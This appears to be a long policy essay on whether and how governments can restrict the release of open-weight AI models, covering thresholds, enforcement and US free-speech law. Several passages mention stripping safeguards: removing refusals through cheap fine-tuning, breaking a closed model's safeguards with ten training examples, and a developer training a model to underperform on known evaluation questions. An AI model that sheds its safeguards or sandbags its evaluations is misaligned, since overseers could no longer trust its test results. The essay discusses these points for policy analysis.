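A user can also improve a model's results by spending more computation at the time of use, which none of these thresholds counts. The model can reason for longer, or the user can run it many times. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts give about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success:

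1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.92.

This works best when the user can easily recognise success. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a novice with 50 laboratory protocols may not know which one is right.

Compute is an even worse measure of how dangerous a modification to a published model is. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter model by training it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, two millionths of that threshold. The rule sensibly protects thousands of people who make harmless changes, but it also leaves out people who make a model dangerous with very little computation. New York's law has a similar gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance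 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host, use or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers.

A fixed threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold, and another 126 that might be. Legislators chose the upper threshold in 2023 with only a few models in mind. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

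Toner distinguishes two aims for a threshold, tracking the frontier and containing a fixed capability. Legislators have to raise the threshold over time for the first aim and lower it for the second. In SB 53, California's legislators chose to track the frontier to avoid burdening smaller companies. They acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

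### Measured capability

A capability threshold applies directly to what a model can do. Many large developers already have such thresholds in their safety frameworks. Zhang describes these frameworks as sets of "if-then" commitments, in which a test result triggers a particular precaution. A company might limit access to verified users if a model crosses a lower threshold, and not release it to the public if it crosses a higher one. In April 2026, nearly all published frameworks had thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

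SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers need quite different tests for biology, hacking and autonomy.

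Hacking is the easiest of these capabilities to test. Evaluators can define the threshold as completing a certain kind of attack without human help, then check whether the model can do it on a simulated network, as in the official tests of Kimi K3.

In biology, a threshold usually depends on how much a model would help a person with a given level of training. Evaluators can set the model automatically marked questions, ask experts to probe it for dangerous help, or run a trial like the laboratory one with novices. Asking volunteers to make a real weapon would be unethical, so a trial has to use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

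Evaluators can test autonomy by giving a model a long project, such as a piece of AI research, and seeing how much it completes without help. They can also check whether it stays within the limits on its access. The results depend heavily on the tools and permissions the model has during the test. Autonomy may be less relevant to the choice between open and closed release. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release increases, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse.

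Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the same ability can lead to different decisions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compares Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4, which the company flagged as potentially posing a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek's open-weight R1. The May 2025 version of R1 did better than Opus 4 on combined general benchmarks. The comparison shows how inconsistent voluntary rules can be, but it doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure that risk and Anthropic hadn't published its risk tests.

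A developer that wants to pass can also choose easy tests, make little effort to bring out the model's full ability, or set the threshold just above the model's score. It could also train the model to do badly on known test questions without removing the underlying ability. Independent evaluators with private tests can prevent some of this, but they need enough access to the model to detect such tactics.

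### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Evaluators can judge a closed model largely by how it behaves with its safeguards on, but they have to test an open-weight model without the safeguards that an attacker can remove. Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate a model's "safety gap" before training it. This gap is the difference in dangerous capability between the model with its safeguards and without them. They cite research that found the gap grows as models get larger.

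Evaluators testing whether an open-weight model is dangerous should remove its refusals, fine-tune it on material from the dangerous field and give it suitable tools, as an attacker would. A model that knows a good deal of biology may need only a little extra training to become much more useful to someone making a weapon, so testing it without that training would underestimate the danger.

The authority can't assume that only weak attackers will use the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. An open release reaches all of them at once, and the strongest groups can publish altered versions for the rest to use. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a capability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

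The threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself. If hospitals fixed security flaws in their software quickly and every DNA supplier screened its orders, a given model would be less dangerous, and an authority could let developers publish more capable models. A threshold that made sense one year could therefore be too strict or too lax a few years later.

Even a thorough test can't prove that an ability is absent. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Chance is part of the reason. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. An attacker who also made 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if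 the true rate were 3 per cent:

1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.95.

With only ten failed attempts, the upper limit would be about 26 per cent.

According to Zhang, when Anthropic reported its inconclusive weapons tests of Claude Opus 4.6, it warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with its current tests. If tests cannot rule out danger, a law that required proof of harmlessness would block nearly every advanced model, while one that required proof of danger might allow some very dangerous models.

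### Distance from the frontier

A rule could instead cover only models close to the most capable ones of their time. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models whose abilities "approach or match the current frontier" in dangerous fields. Such a rule would not apply to most open-weight models, and its threshold would rise automatically as the most capable models improve.

The EU's systemic-risk category works in much the same way, although people often describe it as a compute threshold. A model belongs in the category if it matches the most advanced models, and passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that it does. A developer can try to show the European Commission that its model is less capable than the frontier. As the frontier advances, more developers will have a reasonable case, even if their models are more dangerous than those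 that worried legislators in 2023.

China's draft export rules are also based partly on relative performance. Shivam reports that they list models ranked in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards, alongside criteria based on computation and number of parameters. The proposal would not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so it would affect open weights more than closed services.

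An authority can use a ranking to decide which models to examine first, but not to determine which are dangerous. The fiftieth-best model in a strong year might be dangerous even if the tenth-best in a weak year was harmless. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that it was dangerous even though it trailed the frontier.

Companies can also influence how close to the frontier their models appear to be. A developer that wants to avoid a rule could keep its model off a leaderboard, optimise it for different tests, or wait until a rival releases something better. If closed laboratories keep their best models secret, an authority may not know where the frontier is.

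### Marginal risk as a legal test

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do, is the most relevant measure for deciding whether blocking that release would help. It is hard to write into law because a developer could compare its model with the most dangerous one already public and conclude that its own adds no risk, which would let developers use each release to justify the next.

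California and New York already exclude information from their definitions of catastrophic risk if people can get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that its model only repeats what is in a public textbook, but not that another AI model gives the same answer. This stops developers from using one release to justify the next. However, if an equally capable model is already available everywhere, a new one may count as dangerous under the law even though blocking it would protect nobody.

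The exclusion also covers only information. A model that finds the relevant passages in a thousand papers, explains them and corrects a user's mistakes may be much more useful than the papers, even if every fact in its answers is public. Officials would have to decide whether that help is "substantially similar" to what a library provides.

### Releasing models in stages or on a schedule

*Beyond the Binary* proposes several tiers of access instead of a single line between models that anyone can download and models that nobody can. The access a developer offers would depend on how safe it can show the model to be, and most models could stay fully open. For a model that crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, or letting people work with the model in a "sandbox" without getting the weights.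 They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

They want AI safety institutes to set thresholds and testing methods together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Formal international standards would be too slow at first. A developer could present a "safety case", a structured argument that links precise claims about the model's safety to evidence. This is more useful than a single score because evaluators can challenge each step. But if the demand for "demonstrated safety" meant proof that a dangerous ability is absent, few capable models could qualify.

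Tse and colleagues use three zones:

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. The remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions that others might alter for harm.
- In the yellow zone, the developer limits or delays access. It could admit approved researchers, restrict downloads, or offer the model through its own servers while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
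- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release because the model has crossed a fixed limit, for example in hacking or biology.

The yellow zone is the most useful part of this system because the developer can gather evidence while it can still reverse its decision. Its weakness is that the developer makes the decision. Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, competes with other companies and loses some of the benefit of an early release if it waits.

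The Manhattan Institute, by contrast, wants American laboratories to publish more. It proposes giving them antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases. The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to pass an independent evaluation, and releasing them shouldn't threaten the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute says that models meeting all three conditions exist but that the range is narrow.

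A regular release schedule would help companies plan and could make American open models more attractive. It would also pressure evaluators to approve a model by the promised date, so the plan is safe only if a failed evaluation delays the release, however much business depends on it. Chinese open models could even become so capable that, for a time, any competitive American model would be too dangerous to publish.

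### Three models compared

Three hypothetical models show how much the measures' results can differ. The first is a general assistant with 8 billion parameters. The second is a biology model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens from that field. The third has 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of which are active for each token. It is about six months behind the frontier and about as good at hacking as Kimi K3.

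| Measure | Small general assistant | Small biology model | Large model slightly behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute in FLOP | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| EU thresholds | Above the lower one only | Below both | Above both |
| California and New York threshold | Below | Below | Below |
| Capability tests | Probably no serious danger | Possibly dangerous in biology | Dangerous at hacking |
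| Distance from the frontier | Far behind | Far behind in general, perhaps leading in its field | About six months |
| Marginal risk | Almost none | High if it is dangerous and nothing similar is public | Depends on other open models |

The measures give the same result for the general assistant. Better models are already free to download, and tests would probably find nothing alarming. The EU would require a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but an open-source licence would exempt it from most of the other paperwork.

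They differ most on the biology model. It is below every compute threshold. The California and New York laws would exclude it even if it were larger, because they cover only models with broad training data and general uses. The European Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk, but only if it is general-purpose and its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Tse and colleagues' framework also covers only general-purpose models. A suitable capability test might reveal the danger, but none of these rules would require one.

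How serious this gap is depends on what specialised models can do. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked at specialised biological design tools, such as those for engineering proteins, and found that they couldn't produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. The research organisation RAND looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both concluded that an attacker still needed considerable expertise, so the laws' focus on general models was defensible in 2025. But a user could combine a design tool with a general model that explained how to use it, and testing each separately might miss what they can do together.

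The large model's classification depends on the law as well as the measure. The EU would presume that it poses a systemic risk, while the American laws wouldn't cover it at all. China's draft would cover it because it has two trillion parameters, although its computation is below the draft's limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its developer could ask the EU to lift the classification on the grounds that better models exist, but a hacking test would still show that the model is dangerous.

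The marginal risk of releasing a hacking model could change within a week if another company published an equally good one. An authority that relied only on marginal risk would be strict with the first developer and lenient with the second, which would encourage every company to wait for another to release first. That would at least delay the releases, but if one developer ignored the rule, all the others could then release similar models.

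### Who should have to prove what

When the measures disagree, the outcome depends on who has to prove the case. The EU already divides this burden according to training compute. If a model is trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, its developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts the developer's arguments. Below that threshold, the Commission has to justify designating a model as a systemic risk.

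Compute is a reasonably good way to decide who has to provide evidence of safety, though it is too crude to decide which models are dangerous. Large developers have the weights, the training records and enough money for serious tests. A student who publishes a small model doesn't have comparable resources and can't prove that nobody will ever misuse it.

The developer of a large open-weight model could be required to provide evidence about its dangers without having to prove it safe. It could have to complete specified tests, including tests of versions altered for harm, and let independent evaluators check them. If thorough tests showed no serious danger, the authority would need a specific reason to block the release. If they showed an ability that could enable mass killing, the developer would have to show why publication was still acceptable. If it was unclear whether the model posed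 a danger on that scale, a short delay with a fixed end date would give evaluators time to improve the tests without permanently banning the release.

A developer that claims its model adds little risk should normally have to support the claim, because the developer chooses what to compare the model with. An authority could make this easier by keeping a confidential record of what existing open models can do. Small developers could then ask the authority for a comparison instead of testing dozens of rival models, and the authority could see whether many small increases in risk were adding up.

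The biology model needs a different trigger for testing, since neither its size nor its general performance would single it out. Regulators could require tests from anyone who trains a model on certain especially dangerous biological data, however little computation they use. This rule would apply to a small group of specialists, who probably understand the risk, and would exempt ordinary small models. It would miss a general model that had learned the same material from a broad collection of scientific papers, so the strongest small models would still need regular tests.

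## Whether restrictions would be lawful and enforceable

An authority that finds a model too dangerous to publish still has to keep it away from the people it worries about. In the United States, it may also have to defend the decision in court. Its chances of success depend on which stage the law regulates, from making the chips to using a finished model file on a laptop.

### From chips to personal computers

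| Point of control | Whom the law could bind | What would escape | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers, exporters and resellers | Smuggled, older and foreign-made chips | Large models gradually become harder to run |
| Training | Developers and large data centres | Developers abroad, cheap fine-tuning | None |
| Publication | Developers in the country | Foreign releases and leaks | None |
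| Hosting | Download sites such as Hugging Face | Foreign sites and file-sharing networks | None, though new copies become harder to find |
| Cloud service | Firms that run models or rent out servers | Foreign clouds and private servers | People without their own hardware can't easily run large models |
| Personal computers | Users | Nearly all private use | Police would have to search for them |

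Chips are the easiest of these to control, because few companies make the advanced ones and nobody can copy a chip like a file. Even so, smugglers evade the controls. Gomes cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 processors, more than twice as many as DeepSeek said it had used to train its V3 model in 2024.

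Large training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent, so the two governments together could supervise roughly nine-tenths of it. But the training that makes a finished model dangerous is much harder to detect. In 2024, researchers compromised the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

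A release licence applies when a model is published. It binds a known company with staff and assets in the country, but it doesn't bind a company in Beijing or stop a leak. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

Hosting sites are the next point of control, and the United States has a precedent for using such intermediaries. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to US-based platforms. The Nation (2025) noted that individual users would not face prosecution. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, so even a ban that survives in court may have little effect. A model would also be harder to suppress than TikTok, which stops working without its owner's servers. Kimi K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes,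 so they fit on one ordinary hard disk and take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Removing them from Hugging Face would inconvenience a determined group but not stop it.

Cloud firms matter more for models of that size. The Manhattan Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer open-weight models to customers. A firm that sells a particular model as a service knows what it is running and can withdraw it, while one that rents out bare servers may not know what its customers do with them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but says the firms that provide access are often best placed to deal with abuse. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments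 apply them at the right chokepoints.

None of these measures removes a copy from a private disk. Legislators could make possession a crime, but that would turn people who had downloaded the model legally into offenders, and the police would rarely have grounds to suspect anyone. A more workable law would give businesses a date by which to stop using or offering the model, though most of those who complied would be people who had never meant any harm.

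### Guns, encryption and centrifuges

MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng's argument against a US ban, which is that it would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control say the same, yet governments around the world have banned guns and made the public much safer. He argues that a ban on models that had failed their safety tests would likewise drive them underground, where ordinary companies would find them as unattractive as stolen credit cards.

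The comparison with guns shows that a law can be worthwhile even if some people break it. But a weights file is harder to confiscate than a gun, because its owner can secretly make a thousand copies. Gun bans can also prevent unplanned killings, because a quarrel is less likely to end in death if there is no gun in the house. Restricting weights would not have a similar benefit for pandemics, because starting one deliberately takes planning.

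MacCarthy's other examples, pirated films and sexual images of children, are more like model weights because they are also files. Laws against them have made large websites remove the material and have put some distributors in prison, but both still circulate. A ban on a dangerous model would probably have similar results and mainly hinder people with little skill or patience.

Some people use the gun comparison to argue for the opposite policy. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz criticises a view reported by Politico, that the best protection against a criminal with a dangerous model is to ensure that defenders have the same one. He answers that equal access is already a bad situation, and that defenders should have the better model. His argument supports delaying publication, but not banning it permanently.

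Encryption is a less encouraging precedent. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Programmers spread the code online and in printed books anyway, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the controls. Centrifuges for enriching uranium have been easier to control because they are precision machines that need scarce parts, and inspectors can count them.

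Published weights are much more like encryption software than like centrifuges, since anyone can copy them and send them abroad. The resemblance is weaker before publication. A graduate student can write an encryption program from a description in a journal, but producing Kimi K3's weights takes a huge number of scarce processors, which makes it more like enriching uranium. The history of encryption is therefore good evidence that a ban after publication would fail, but weak evidence about a licence that applies before publication.

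Gomes favours hardware controls in which chips would verify what they were running, a technique called attestation, and limit large unapproved jobs. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges that the chips already in use and the scale of the task are obstacles. Another weakness is that a chip might confirm that a biology model is an approved version without revealing whether its user is working on a vaccine or a weapon.

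### Whether bans push use out of sight

Gomes also argues that restrictions can make AI less safe if governments offer no supervised alternative. People would turn to informal channels and providers outside Western regulation, so fewer would use auditable services. Tech Policy Press similarly says that broad export controls could make it harder to see where models are going.

The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes relies partly on chip smuggling and a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Both findings show that people evade rules on AI, but the smuggling involved hardware, and the employees were using legal public tools that their employers had banned. Neither finding shows how many people obeyed. To show that bans backfire,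 researchers would need to compare total use or harm before and after a ban, which Gomes does not do for open weights.

To see when displacement would matter, suppose 100 people try to misuse a model on a cloud service whose monitoring stops half of them, so 50 get help. If a ban closes the service, those who persist run the model somewhere unmonitored, and all of them get help. The ban increases successful misuse if more than 50 of the 100 persist and reduces it if fewer do.

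If the same 100 people were already running the model on their own machines, nobody was monitoring them, so the ban would not reduce supervision. Displacement is therefore a serious objection to driving open-weight models off well-run cloud services, but a weak one to blocking a model before anybody has it. Gomes accepts that a restriction would displace fewer users if it came with monitored cloud services and subsidised access to them.

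### Whether publishing weights is free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If model weights count as speech, requiring a licence to release them would be a prior restraint.

The best-known precedent comes from the encryption dispute, and Rozenshtein (2024) recounts it in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written, along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused permission for both, Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were protected speech. In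 1999, a panel of appeal judges agreed that source code was speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other, but left open whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was also speech. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule. The opinion therefore binds no one, although other courts have adopted much of its reasoning.

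Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that model weights are not speech. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't read a list of billions of numbers, whose main use is to instruct a machine. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though giving someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works.

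Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also compare weights to object code. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms and the text people produce with a model. They favour restricting dangerous models. A later version of the paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes itself as a starting point rather than the final word.

An essay on the legal website Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models differ from other software because they are models of expressive activity, and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. According to the essay, lawmakers could still regulate AI systems, but they would have to be far more precise about what they were regulating.

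Nobody can read weights, which is a good reason not to treat them as speech in themselves, but restricting them might still violate the rights of people who use them. Nobody reads the object code of a video game either, yet Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban the game, because people have a right to play it. He says most people don't need the weights to use AI, since they use closed models or run models in the cloud. This argument is less convincing in the case of a lawyer who can't send a client's documents to another company.

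Other sceptics also leave room for some First Amendment protection. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that a chatbot's answer does not express the views of its user or developer, but that the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, when the government regulates tools that help people speak. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* likewise rejects the idea that the First Amendment has no bearing on weights.

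Even if courts decided that weights were speech, some restrictions could survive. In 2001 an appeals court applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A licence that blocked only models shown to help people cause mass deaths would serve an interest any court would consider compelling.

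Such a licence would be harder to defend in court if the same model was already on a foreign website, because courts are reluctant to restrict speech when the restriction can't achieve its purpose. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

A ban on Chinese models would also raise a First Amendment problem, because Americans have a right to receive foreign speech, even from a Chinese company that has no First Amendment rights when operating outside the United States. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from other countries.

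### Building a licence that could survive in court

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. This is prudent, because a court might otherwise strike down the whole system after developers and officials had come to depend on it.

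Older censorship cases show what such protections could be. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film licensing, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and either approve the film or go to court, where the censor had to prove that the law did not protect the film. Courts also expect clear standards that limit what officials can refuse. A licence for weights could likewise have a published list of dangers that justify refusal, a deadline of perhaps 60 days for a decision and a prompt hearing before a judge.

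Under these rules, a government could require developers to hand over test results, but it would have to justify every refusal itself. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept licensing of model releases if it has procedural safeguards. They expect much more resistance to secrecy rules for AI research, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

The US government's June order against Anthropic had none of these protections. *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called it "a prior restraint or a licensing system" and complained that the public never learned what the specific threat was or which law the government had used.

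Any licensing system also needs a legal basis, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. One obstacle is the major questions doctrine, under which courts won't read a vague law as giving the executive sweeping new powers. According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, three justices relied on this doctrine when the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let President Trump impose tariffs. The Act also bars the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", a clause that helped to defeat orders against TikTok in 2020. It is unsettled whether model weights are informational materials.

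Export law has a similar gap, because US rules generally exempt published software. An essay on LessWrong points out that the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights covered only closed weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule four months later. Officials could write a new rule for open weights, but an article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. That would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The surest legal basis would be a new act of Congress that named the dangers, the responsible agency and the procedure for appeals.

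### What governments have done so far

As of late November 2026, the US government has not imposed a general restriction on publishing weights. In 2024 NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, recommended collecting evidence about open-weight models and comparing it with set thresholds before deciding whether to change policy. The Trump administration has since set up a voluntary pre-release review of models' hacking abilities. Tech Brew reports that the review covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models and that the White House has not explained why.

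Tech Brew suggests that one likely reason for the exclusion is that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after the review. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He also calls the review "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate may face export controls.

The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not cooperate. The institute objects that nobody has said which agency is in charge or what counts as a failure. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict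 a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Their shared objection to unlimited official discretion is notable because the two think tanks disagree about most regulation.

The administration's latest idea is to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker (2026) cites a November Reuters report that officials at the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the plan. They have not adopted it. Reuters described it as part of a campaign to "name and shame" users without abandoning the administration's opposition to regulation. Two members of Congress had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models.

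Disclosure would leave every model available, so it would do almost nothing to stop criminals from misusing them. It might help customers who worry about hidden flaws, though the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted that it would achieve "nothing". His fellow podcast host David Friedberg fears that labels would favour closed models, and would rather punish people for what they do with software.

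A disclosure rule would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that makes AI developers describe their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) explains that he treated the descriptions as commercial information that helps people choose between models. Elon Musk's company xAI has appealed, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Unlike the California law, the federal plan would apply to businesses that use a model rather than to its developer.

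China may go further than the United States. Public comment on its draft export controls closed on 15 November. If the final rules apply to published weights, Chinese developers could need official permission to release models as large as Kimi K3. The government might want to protect Chinese technology rather than public safety, but the effect on the supply of open weights would be much the same.

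### What one country can achieve alone

The United States could do more by itself than any other country, because its laws bind Nvidia, Hugging Face and the largest cloud firms. It could stop an American developer from publishing a dangerous model and make it inconvenient for American businesses to use a dangerous foreign one. It couldn't prevent Moonshot AI from publishing a model in China, or a criminal in a third country from downloading it. Most other governments have few large developers or hosting sites within their borders, and could do little more than control their own purchasing and punish crimes committed with a model.

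A national release licence gains time only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. After Kimi K3's release, for example, blocking an American model that was no better at hacking would have gained no time.

A broad American restriction could also backfire. According to another article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere to build on Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute says independent tests have found those models far easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards), and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. A narrow licence would carry less of this risk, because most of these organisations don't need the few models it would block.

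MacCarthy thinks the United States could gain influence over foreign developers by letting them sell to Americans only if they follow its safety rules. That might persuade a company that earns a lot from American customers. But a developer that cared more about reputation or national prestige could give up the sales and publish the weights anyway.

He therefore looks to cooperation with China, noting that the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, but not to limit any release. If both governments required models to be tested for the same few dangers before publication, the rules would cover most of the companies now able to train a frontier model. As training gets cheaper, they would have to bring in more countries.
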